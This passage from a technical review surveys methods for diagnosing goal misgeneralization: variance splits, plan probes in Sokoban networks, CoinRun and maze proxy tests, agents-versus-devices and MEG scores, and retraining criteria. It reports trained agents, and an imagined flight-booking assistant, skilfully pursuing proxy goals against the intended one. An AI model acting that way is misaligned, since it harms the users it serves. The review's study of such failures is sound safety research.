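All three agents have a mean squared error of 36. The agent that always stops at 6 may have a different destination. The one that lands on either side of the target has no consistent error. The agent in the last row is usually right but was far off once, which could be an accident or an occasional switch to another goal.

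Low variance doesn't establish a goal, because an agent that freezes at the start of every run or always gets stuck under the same ledge is also perfectly consistent. An agent can also pursue a goal competently and still end up in different places, for example if it heads for the nearest object of a certain colour and the objects move between runs. The split is most useful once other measurements have shown that the agent can still get around. It also requires some source of variation. If the experimenter always selects the agent's most probable action in a maze where nothing else moves, every run from the same square is identical, so the setup guarantees zero variance.

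Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied the split to language models. They asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance, summed over all questions $i$:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}.$$

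The experiments generally took at least 30 samples per question. The models, all from 2025, included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about AI risk, and real programming problems. For multiple-choice questions, the experiments used a version of the split based on probabilities over the answers. For programming, they recorded which unit tests each attempt passed and compared the results with a perfect record of passing every test.

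Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also split the samples for each question at their median length. The longer half was more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest ones tended to be less consistent, though the researchers call this trend noisy.

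Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective before they could follow it reliably over many steps. They concluded that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

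The evidence does not fully support that conclusion for the kind of failure discussed here. Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise while behaviour becomes more reliable. If bias squared falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 3, the ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.75 although both kinds of error have shrunk. More importantly, nobody had designed these tasks to include a proxy goal that worked in training and failed in the test. Hägele and colleagues worry that bias would dominate where the training objective is badly specified. A proxy that training never penalised could produce the same kind of consistent error even with a correct reward. Their results are a good reason to run a language-model agent many times on long tasks before attributing a goal to it, but they do not show how often such agents misgeneralize.

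### Reading plans inside the network

All of these measures infer a plan from behaviour. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan inside the Sokoban network. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the network's internal activations as input. For every square on the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar classifiers given only the board, so the network had already computed much of what the agent would do.

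A probe can pick up information that the network never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the activations and watched what the agent did. They designed levels where the agent normally takes a short route instead of a long one, then edited the activations to represent the long route. The agent took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of levels, depending on which of the network's three layers they edited. Edits meant to reroute a box worked in 56 to 81 per cent of levels. Edits of similar size in random directions succeeded on average in at most about a third of levels.

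Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) used standard hard puzzles instead of specially designed ones. Their box probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing the box plan changed the agent's action as intended in 49 per cent of cases, or 82 per cent when they tried every alternative direction and counted any success that didn't obviously ruin the puzzle. By the same two measures, edits to the plan for the agent's own path worked only 7 and 21 per cent of the time. When the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it, so the recovery from the disturbance was visible in its internal plan.

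In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went on to find the parts of the network that store the plan, so that they could read it without a probe. Each of these "path channels" is a map of the board that marks where a box or the agent will move in a particular direction. Wiping the stored values of all 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 other channels. Wiping only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another path take over.

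The studies differ on how much this resembles deliberate search. Bush and colleagues found signs that the network evaluates plans and drops bad ones. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it compares the value of several complete plans, though they had low confidence in that conclusion. The disagreement matters little for diagnosing a failure, because it is enough that the network represents a sequence of future moves and that this sequence drives its behaviour.

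After a shift, such evidence could distinguish failures that look the same in behavior. Suppose a mouse gets stuck halfway through a maze. If its decoded plan runs unbroken to the old corner, the mouse was heading there and failed on the way. If the plan leads to the cheese, the goal is intact and the mouse failed to carry it out. A few disconnected fragments would suggest that its planning broke down. In Keys and Chests, a planned path that ends at the inventory display would support the interpretation that the agent was pursuing the display. But an empty or garbled result would be hard to interpret, because a probe trained on familiar levels may stop working on unfamiliar ones. The experimenter would first have to check that the probe still predicts the agent's moves in shifted levels where the agent succeeds.

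The Sokoban researchers did test their networks in unfamiliar conditions. Bush and colleagues show examples of plans forming in levels with extra boxes, with walls that appear and disappear, and with no agent on the board. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced their network's output stage, and the network then solved some puzzles much larger than its training levels. In the 2025 study, they steered it through a 40-by-40 level by strengthening the connections that extend paths. The goal in all these tests was still to get the boxes onto the targets, so no proxy conflicted with it. The 2024 study mentions goal misgeneralization only as a reason for the research and a problem the research might one day help correct.

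To apply the method to CoinRun or the cheese maze, researchers would also have to find out whether the agents in those environments plan at all. The Sokoban network has a memory and repeats its computation several times before each move, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agents have no memory. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a memoryless network that plays Sokoban, but they left open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment learns to plan. An agent that only runs right and jumps at obstacles may have no long plan to decode, even if it crosses every level.

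## Testing which goal the behaviour serves

An agent can cross a level by a short route and in a sensible order without revealing which goal it was pursuing. If it runs to the right, it may be seeking the end wall, trying to move right wherever that leads, or pressing right out of habit. An experimenter can say that the agent redirected its skill towards a particular goal only if that goal explains its behaviour better than the alternatives do, including the possibility that it has no goal.

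### Moving right or seeking the wall

In ordinary CoinRun levels, moving right and going to the end wall require the same actions. Langosco and colleagues' agent could have been doing either, and so could the agent that Armstrong and colleagues show jumping against the right-hand wall. To distinguish between these two proxies, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. An agent heading for the wall should stay there, or come back if it overshoots, while an agent that moves right should keep going.

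The agent reached the passable wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate of stopping or turning back is 2.6 per cent. This is strong evidence that the wall was not the agent's destination.

Going past the wall is weaker evidence that moving right is a goal. In training, the coin stood next to the wall and touching the coin ended the episode, so the agent never had to stop at the wall and never saw what lay beyond it. An agent that presses right out of habit would also have gone past. A better test would use levels where the agent must first go left to get further right, because an agent that is trying to get to the right would take the detour, while one that is only repeating an action would keep pushing against the obstacle.

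The system that Langosco and colleagues trained has an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. They also collected the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

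The actor and the critic therefore learned different proxies. In a typical episode with the passable wall, the critic's value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the actor walked on into states that the critic rated lower. An experimenter who inferred the agent's goal from the value estimates would have concluded that it was to reach the wall, and would have predicted the wrong behaviour. The critic guides training but does not choose actions in the test, so its estimates are poor evidence of what the actor is heading for.

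The estimates also don't show that the network can't detect coins. Langosco and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected the critic's output. The end wall stood out most, but the coin was sometimes prominent too.

### Colour against shape

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem, which shared the target's colour, and a red line, which shared its shape. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, the agent usually went for the gem. It did so 89 per cent of the time in 102 runs, leaving out those where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

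That exclusion is sensible, because a forced crossing doesn't show which object the agent prefers. But they mention no matching exclusion for mazes where the gem blocked the way to the line. An agent heading for the line in such a maze would have touched the gem first, which could inflate the gem's share.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more serious problem when they reran the experiment. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The objects that remained were one to four pixels in size, hardly enough to show a shape.

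The 89 per cent therefore overstates how often the agent chose colour over shape. Leaving aside the levels where the gem was invisible, suppose the agent always took the gem when the line was invisible. If the line was invisible in half of these levels, the agent would have reached 89 per cent overall by choosing the gem in only 78 per cent of the levels where both were visible.

To make the comparison fairer, Ramanauskas and Şimşek used five-by-five mazes without dead ends, where both objects were visible and the agent could always avoid one on the way to the other. They trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. They then tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels and recorded which object it preferred and how long its episodes lasted on average. A trained agent normally took 4 steps to reach an object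 and one acting at random took 96, so they counted a preference as competent only if the episodes stayed short.

They also measured accidental contact by making one object invisible. Agents heading for the visible object stepped on the invisible one about 20 per cent of the time, so choosing an object in 80 per cent of runs amounted to a full preference for it.

Most of the 100 agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. When a green line replaced the red one, many preferred the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace the difference to how a computer stores colour. Yellow consists of a red and a green signal, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either. An agent that relies on the green signal can detect a green line and a yellow gem, but it barely detects a red line.

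On black backgrounds, agents that chose green lines over red ones also tended to choose the yellow gem over the red line, as this explanation predicts. However, the first preference accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation in the second. The researchers also could not say why agents trained on a red line, which has only one signal, split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem.

Many of these agents pursued neither of the candidate goals the experimenters had named, "yellow" and "line". A list of candidates should therefore include features of the input the agent receives, such as brightness in one colour channel. A preference found in one trained network may also be absent from another trained with a different seed.

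### Choices among many objects

Testing whether an agent has stable preferences takes more than one pair of objects. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested agents on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects. They first trained each agent to reach an object of one colour and shape in a maze, then trained some agents on a second object. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first and how often it reached neither.

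They checked whether one score per object could account for all of an agent's choices. In this model, the probability of choosing object A over object B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}},$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose A over B and B over C 73 per cent of the time each, and A over C 88 per cent of the time. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A cannot fit any set of scores.

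Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agent's choices in the rest. In 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The agents had trained with only one object in each maze, so nothing in training had required a consistent ranking.

Shape influenced these choices more than colour did, the opposite of the original result with the gem and the line. The objects were easier to make out because the agents saw mazes of only 8 by 8 squares in images of 128 by 128 pixels. Each agent had a single training run, so the effect of the random seed on any one agent is unknown, though the pattern held across many combinations of goals.

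Agents trained on one object and then another often kept preferring features of the first, even when the second shared none of them. An experimenter listing possible proxies should therefore include anything the agent was rewarded for earlier in training.

If an agent ranks objects consistently, its choices aren't erratic, but they could still come from a simple reflex. For example, an agent that always turns towards whatever is brightest in the green channel would rank every object consistently without planning a route to any of them.

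### Detours

A detour test measures how many extra steps an agent will take to collect an object. The experimenter places the object a known number of steps off the agent's usual route and sets up the environment so that touching it does not end the episode. An agent that lengthens its route to collect the object gives it some weight, and varying the extra distance shows how much.

Suppose the old corner is 20 steps away and a piece of cheese adds 10 steps to the trip. With a discount factor of 0.999, arriving 10 steps later lowers the corner's value from 0.980 to 0.970. An ideal planner would therefore take the detour if the cheese were worth just 1 per cent as much as the corner, and would refuse only if the cheese were worth almost nothing to it. Trained agents are not ideal planners, so the results are safer for ranking objects than for calculating what each is worth.

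The test needs two controls. Runs with an invisible object show how often the agent hits it by accident, and runs with a visible but unrewarded object in the same place show whether the agent approaches anything unusual. If the agent makes a longer detour for cheese than for a neutral object, novelty alone doesn't explain the difference. If the agent doesn't make a detour, the result is harder to interpret because the agent may not have recognised the object.

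The closest published data come from Mini and colleagues, who studied a maze network that sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. Reaching the cheese ended the episode, so the network had to choose between the two and could not detour to one on the way to the other. They predicted its choice from the walking distance between the cheese and the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the straight-line distance between those same two points, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. Their predictions were right in 82.4 per cent of held-out mazes, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting the cheese.

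The network's choice therefore depends partly on the layout. But Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after they allowed for the length of the walk. Straight-line distance wouldn't affect an agent that weighed only the length of the route, since it can't walk through walls. They concluded that seeing the cheese nearby prompts the network to pursue it. "Seeks the corner unless cheese is close" describes the network better than either goal alone.

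### Agents and devices

All of these tests compare one goal with another, but an experimenter also needs to test whether the system has a goal at all. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) proposed a way to do this, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. A falling stone is easier to predict from the laws of motion than by assuming it wants to reach the ground. A program that plays Go well is easier to predict from the goal of winning than from its millions of weights, even if it reacts to each position without searching ahead.

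Orseau and colleagues turned this into a calculation. An "agent" is a policy described by a goal it pursues more or less reliably. A "device" is a policy described by a table that lists an action for each input. The experimenter calculates how probable the observed route $\tau$ is under each kind of description:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} \eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\, p(\tau \mid R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} \eta_{\text{dev}}(d)\, p(\tau \mid d).$$

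The first sum, the agent mixture, runs over every candidate goal $R$. The second, the device mixture, runs over every table $d$. The weights $\eta$ are prior probabilities, which add up to 1 within each mixture. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the route came from an agent is

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

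To calculate $p(\tau \mid R)$, Orseau and colleagues assume that the agent takes a best action for its goal with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and another action otherwise. They don't know $\varepsilon$, so they average over all values from 0 to 1. If there are four actions, exactly one is best at each step, and the agent takes the best one in $k$ of $T$ steps, the result is

$$p(\tau \mid R) = \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{T-k} \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{k}}.$$

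In the T-shaped maze, the cheese is at the dead end on the right, and the mouse goes two steps up and three steps left to the old corner. If its goal is the corner, all five steps are best, so the probability of this path is 1/6. If its goal is the cheese, only the first two steps are best, and the probability is 1/1,620. This single run is therefore 270 times as likely if the goal is the corner as if it is the cheese.

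The device in their experiments receives only its last action and the type of cell it is facing, and its table gives an action for each combination. Such a table can also easily describe the mouse's run, because the mouse keeps going while the way ahead is empty and turns left at a wall. If the mouse starts out facing up the stem, the device mixture gives the run a probability of 1/400.

If each of the maze's nine squares is equally likely to be the goal, the corner alone contributes 1/9 × 1/6, or 1/54, and the evidence favours the agent description by at least 7 to 1. With 400 equally likely goals, the corner would contribute only 1/2,400, and the evidence could favour the device description. The result for a short run therefore depends on how many possible goals the experimenter lists.

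Orseau and colleagues tried the method on hand-made routes in a grid with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. One system turned whenever it faced a wall. The method classified it as a device, though an observer might describe it as avoiding walls. Another system took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and the method still classified it as an agent because so few other routes would have reached the balloon.

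Another route headed for one balloon and then switched to a second. The method classified the route as an agent's only when the agent mixture allowed for a change of goal. Otherwise, the device mixture explained the route better. An experimenter who assumes a single goal could therefore mistake a competent agent with two goals, such as the network that Mini and colleagues studied, for one that has lost its skill.

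### The four scripted routes

Langosco and colleagues used this method to check their formal definition of goal misgeneralization. They scripted four behaviours in a 20-by-20 grid. The candidate goals were the intended target and every accessible square, and they gave each the same prior weight.

The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower score means a better prediction.

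| Scripted behaviour | Agent score | Device score | Reported probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the target in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the usual place after the target has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves, unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

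The last column follows from the difference between the two scores. If $\Delta$ is the agent score minus the device score, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}.$$

For the path to the target's old location, $\Delta$ is −15.9, and the probability of a device is about one in eight million. For the randomly moving agent, $\Delta$ is 3, which gives a probability of 0.047, not 0.0674.

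Rounding could account for this. A score printed as 72 could be anywhere from 71.5 to 72.5, and one printed as 69 could be from 68.5 to 69.5, so the true difference could be from 2 to 4 and the probability from 0.119 to 0.018. A difference of about 2.63 would give 0.0674.

Averaging could have a similar effect if the table combines several runs. If the differences in two runs are 1 and 5, the probabilities are 0.269 and 0.007, which average 0.138, but the average difference of 3 gives a probability of 0.047. One ambiguous run can dominate an average of probabilities, so an experimenter should report the difference for each run or their sum.

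The two scores for the random mover are also close to what chance would give. A policy that picks uniformly among four directions gives any 50-step route a score of 50 × ln 4, or 69.3. The device mixture does about as well as this policy and the agent mixture does slightly worse, so neither captures much of a pattern. Orseau and colleagues' random walk of 100 steps scored 141.6 as a device and 144.1 as an agent, while uniform guessing would have scored 138.6. The method still gave a 92 per cent probability of a device, because it allows only two explanations. Adding random choice as a third explanation would show when the other two both fit badly.

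The mixtures alone do not show whether an agent has the wrong goal. The agent that still finds the moved target and the one that goes to the target's old location both get 0.9999, and only their rewards differ. To find out which goal a route serves, the experimenter has to compare the terms inside the agent mixture, as with the corner and the cheese above.

### How far the result carries

Langosco and colleagues wrote the four behaviours by hand, so the result shows that the calculation can separate clear-cut cases. They did not apply it to their trained maze or CoinRun agents, whose behaviour is messier.

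The method can miss an agent's goal when the agent makes many mistakes. Consider a 50-step run with 400 candidate goals and one best action at each step. If an agent heading for the corner takes the best action half the time, which is twice the rate of chance, the score for the corner is about 69.9, slightly worse than the 69.3 for uniform guessing. Pooling four such runs fixes this if the agent has the same goal in all of them. The score for the corner is then about 257, better than the 277 for guessing.

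The comparison also depends on what the device can see. Langosco and colleagues let their device see only the type of cell in front of it, while the agent description uses the agent's position in the grid. Letting the device see its position too would make it weaker on a single run, though the comparison seems fairer. A shortest path never visits the same square twice, so if the device's table has one entry per square, earlier steps don't help predict later ones. If all tables are equally likely beforehand, each step has a probability of 1/4, and a 20-step path scores 27.7. The agent description scores at most 9.0 if each step has one best action, even with 400 candidate goals.

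Over many runs in the same grid, the device can learn an entry for every square. It then predicts a corner-seeking agent as well as the agent description does, and the gap between the two stops growing. Each entry adds ln 4 to the device's description length, so 400 entries add about 555, while naming one goal out of 400 adds only about 6. The agent description is still the better one because it is shorter, even though the device can produce the same behaviour.

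A device that takes its position as input is also a better model of lost skill. If each square has its own degree of randomness, a table of actions by position can describe the scripted agent that follows one memorised route, which a device with input from only one cell ahead cannot do. The scripted failure would therefore still be classified as a device, probably by a larger margin over many runs. In new mazes, a table of positions no longer helps, so a serious rival to the agent description would need the walls as input.

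Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a useful prior over goals is generally hard, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large, complex environments. In a small grid, a program can solve the maze for every candidate square. For CoinRun, they mention the option of training a new agent for each candidate goal to see how it behaves. At about 30 hours of computing per agent, 400 goals would take 12,000 hours.

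### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed an alternative that needs no device mixture. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the amount by which a goal improves predictions of the agent's actions over random guessing. For a policy $\pi$ and a goal $U$,

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_{\beta}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right].$$

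Here $a_t$ is the action the agent takes in state $s_t$, and $|A|$ is the number of possible actions. The model policy $\pi_\beta$ pursues $U$ with competence set by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ it acts at random, and as $\beta$ rises it chooses the best actions more reliably. It is always as random as its level of success allows, so it adds no further assumptions about behaviour. Trying every value of $\beta$ allows an agent that pursues $U$ with little skill to score above zero.

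In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model predicts its choices with an average log probability of −0.50. Guessing gives −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

The same calculation can compare two goals. Suppose the old corner is always on the left.

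| What the mouse does | MEG for the cheese | MEG for the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always goes to the corner | 0 | 0.69 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |

The last row shows that the measure gives a policy that does as badly as possible on a goal the same high score as one that does as well as possible. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when the policy does worse than random. Even with this change, the cheese has to appear on both sides, because if it were always on the right, a mouse that seeks the corner and one that avoids the cheese would behave identically.

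Reaching the corner should also require different turns in different mazes. Any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of performing those actions. A mouse that turns left by habit would therefore look fully goal-directed if the corner were always on the left.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid where the agent must reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the policy more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, although the policy was still optimal. Many policies reach an easy goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it.

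MEG can also search for a goal the experimenter has not named. The program adjusts a neural network that assigns a value to each state, to make the resulting goal predict the behaviour as well as possible. The search may miss the best goal, so the result is a lower bound. In the enlarged goal area, the search found a narrower goal than the official one, because the optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares.

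The measure shares some of the weaknesses of the agents-and-devices test. It may be impractical in large environments. Recordings are not enough, because the experimenter must be able to run different policies in the environment. A low score may only mean that the experimenter didn't measure what the agent was pursuing. Because the only comparison is with random guessing, a reflex that happens to lead to the corner can score well.

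MEG also describes behaviour in one set of situations, so the score can change when those situations do. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal might keep predicting behaviour after a shift while a spurious one stops, but they leave this to future work. In a suspected case of goal misgeneralization, the experimenter could calculate the scores for the corner and the cheese before and after moving the cheese. If the agent kept its skill and pursued the corner throughout, the corner's score should stay high and the cheese's should fall.

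### Whether behaviour can settle the question

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) challenges the assumptions behind both the study of behaviour and the search for goals inside a network, and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. The calculations above give that view some support, since the answers change with the list of goals and with what the device can see. But an experimenter doesn't need an objective measure to compare the corner with the cheese. If one goal predicts the mouse's turns far better than the other under every reasonable choice of settings, the comparison is informative whether or not the mouse really has a goal.

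*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) sets out assumptions under which behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The agent must observe everything relevant, pursue its goal optimally and generalize perfectly to new environments, and the experimenter must be free to design those environments. For a trained agent in a maze, usually only the last assumption holds, and a failed test gives particular reason to doubt perfect generalization.

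That paper also assesses agents against their internal picture of the environment, not just the real environment. This matters for the mouse, because it would walk to the corner in pursuit of the cheese if its network still represented the cheese as being there. Every test of its route would then wrongly suggest that its goal was the corner.

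## Testing whether the agent could still achieve the intended goal

An agent that always runs to the end of the level without fetching a coin from a ledge may know how to fetch it, or may never have learned. Its route looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to redirect the agent towards the intended goal and see how much help it needs to get there.

### Skills the proxy never required

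Collecting a moved coin takes more than crossing the level. The agent has to recognise a coin that isn't next to the end wall and steer towards it, which may mean stopping, climbing onto a platform or going back to the left. If the coin is always at the far right in training, the agent has little reason to learn any of this. It could therefore score perfectly on arrivals, efficiency and coherence even if its network doesn't respond to coins at all.

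Such a gap makes the failure a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition, but not under Langosco and colleagues'. Langosco and colleagues are concerned about harm, and an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad situations whether or not it could have pursued the right one. An experimenter can avoid the dispute by separately reporting the agent's skill at the proxy and its ability to achieve the intended goal.

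The second result is easy to overlook. Shah and colleagues say that the agent that follows a partner around coloured spheres can cross the world and imitate another agent, but they don't list working out the right order to visit the spheres alone as one of its capabilities.

### The quick-tuning criterion

Shah and colleagues consider a model capable of task X in setting Y if someone can quickly tune it to perform X well in Y, relative to learning X from scratch. Tuning could mean further training on a small amount of data or, for a language model, a better prompt.

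For a CoinRun agent that ignores moved coins, the criterion suggests the following procedure:

1. Choose a passing score on new levels with moved coins, such as an average of 9 out of 10.
2. Continue training the misdirected agent on other levels with moved coins, using the original reward.
3. Train a fresh network of the same design on the same levels.
4. Test both at regular intervals, plot their learning curves, and divide the number of steps the misdirected agent needs to pass by the number the fresh one needs.

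The passing score has to be well above what the agent gets by accident. The standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained would average about 5.9, so it would immediately meet a passing score of 5.

The ratio has a weakness, because the misdirected agent can already run and jump, whereas the fresh network has to learn everything. A third agent can show how much this head start matters. The experimenter first trains it with an invisible coin at the end of every level, so it learns to cross levels without ever seeing a coin, and then retrains it in the same way as the misdirected agent. All the numbers below are invented.

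| Agent | Steps needed to average 9 out of 10 | Ratio to the fresh network |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh network | 120 million | 1 |
| Trained with an invisible coin | 24 million | 0.2 |
| Misdirected agent | 6 million | 0.05 |

The misdirected agent learns 20 times faster than the fresh network. Being able to cross levels accounts for a factor of five, since the agent that had never seen a coin also has that skill and learns five times faster than the fresh network. The remaining factor of four suggests that the misdirected agent had learned something about coins in its original training. If it had needed 24 million steps, like the agent that had never seen a coin, its ratio of 0.2 might still have looked like quick tuning, but there would be no sign that it knew anything about coins.

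Agents also differ by chance, so the experimenter should repeat each kind of training with several random seeds and report the spread of the ratios.

### How much tuning is too much

With enough retraining, almost any network of a suitable design will learn to collect coins, so eventual success is weak evidence of what the original agent could do. Shah and colleagues give no numerical limit on retraining. The experimenter could set one in advance, for example 5 per cent of the steps an untrained network needs, and publish the whole learning curve so that readers can apply a different limit.

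The experimenter can also restrict what the tuning changes, for example by retraining only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into actions. If the agent then collects moved coins, the earlier layers must already have carried the information it needed. This test is stricter, and an agent could fail it because the earlier layers carry the information in a form that one layer cannot use.

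A failed attempt to retrain the agent is weaker evidence than a quick success, because the learning rate may have been too low or the agent may have explored too little. A policy that moves right 99 per cent of the time rarely turns back for a coin it has passed, so it rarely earns the reward that would reinforce turning back. A fresh network has fewer skills but acts more randomly, so it may discover that reward sooner. Before concluding that the ability is missing, an experimenter should try several learning rates, encourage more random actions, and perhaps train the agent to imitate recordings of a player that fetches coins.

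Shah and colleagues call their definition provisional because it is hard to say what a capability is in a neural network, and they hope others will improve on it. The test result depends on the tuning method. The comparison with learning from scratch also works badly for easy tasks. If an untrained mouse learns to find cheese in a tiny maze in 10,000 steps, and any retraining takes at least 5,000 steps to have an effect, no agent can get a ratio below 0.5, however skilled it is.

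### An assistant that books flights

Shah and colleagues also describe an imaginary case in which the criterion gives an exact answer. An assistant books flights for a user called Alice. It scores each flight by weighting its cost, its number of stops and whether any part of it is at night. It learns by searching for weights that would have led to Alice's past choices, then books the highest-scoring flight.

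Alice dislikes cost, stops and night flights, and her true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flights. The assistant happens to find the weights 1, −5 and 2, which favour expensive night flights. The table shows both sets of scores for her two past choices. She took the non-stop flight each time.

| Past choice | Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
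|---|---|---|---|
| First | Cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| First | Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| First | Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Second | Cost 8, non-stop, night | −11 | 10 |
| Second | Cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| Second | Cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |

Both sets of weights give the highest score to the flight Alice took, so the assistant cannot tell from her choices which set is right. Suppose she can now choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 4 and a night flight that costs 9. Her own weights score them −4 and −12, so she wants the day flight, but the assistant books the night flight because the learned weights score them 4 and 11.

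Shah and colleagues assume that quick tuning means changing the assistant's three weights directly, and use this to decide what it is capable of. Setting the weights to −1, −5 and −3 makes the assistant choose as Alice would, so it was capable of the intended task and the bad booking is a case of goal misgeneralization. It is also capable of always choosing the most expensive flight, with weights of 1, 0 and 0. But it is not capable of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature that counts them. If Alice had wanted that trip, a wrong booking would have been a failure of capability.

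The answer is exact because the assistant's goal consists of three numbers that anyone can change without altering the rest of the program. Even so, Shah and colleagues call the choice of what counts as quick tuning a "thorny question". An ordinary trained network has no such numbers, but some agents have a separate input for their target.

### Giving the agent its target

A goal-conditioned agent receives a target as part of its input and has learned to reach many different targets. In some designs, one part of the agent chooses a target and another part, the low-level policy, travels there. An experimenter can then give the low-level policy the intended target directly. If the policy reliably reaches the cheese, but the agent keeps choosing the old corner when it sets its own target, the fault is in the choice of target. If the policy gets lost on the way to the cheese, the agent lacks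 a skill it needs for the intended goal.

Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar separation to find out why a planning agent failed. The agent crosses a 12-by-12 grid in which 40 per cent of the squares, on average, are lava. It generates intermediate squares, estimates how hard it is to get from each to the others, plans a path through them, and uses a low-level policy to head for the next one. Zhao replaced either the plan or the low-level policy with a perfect one computed from the true map. With both replaced, the agent would always succeed, so any failure that remains after one replacement must come from the part that is still learned. Zhao found that errors in both parts reduced the agent's performance, even on the 50 grids it had trained on.

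Zhao also trained a variant that always targeted the final goal. It learned more slowly than the planning agent and caught up only once its low-level policy was good enough to travel long distances. Early in training, this variant had the right target, so it failed only because it lacked the ability to reach it.

In a second environment, with a sword, a shield and a monster, Zhao measured how often agents chose impossible targets and, separately, how badly they misjudged whether they could reach a target. About 3 per cent of the targets that one agent generated could never occur, and about 5 per cent were out of reach from its current situation, such as not having the sword when it had already picked it up. When Zhao added a component that learned to reject such targets, the agent pursued them less often and did better on new tasks.

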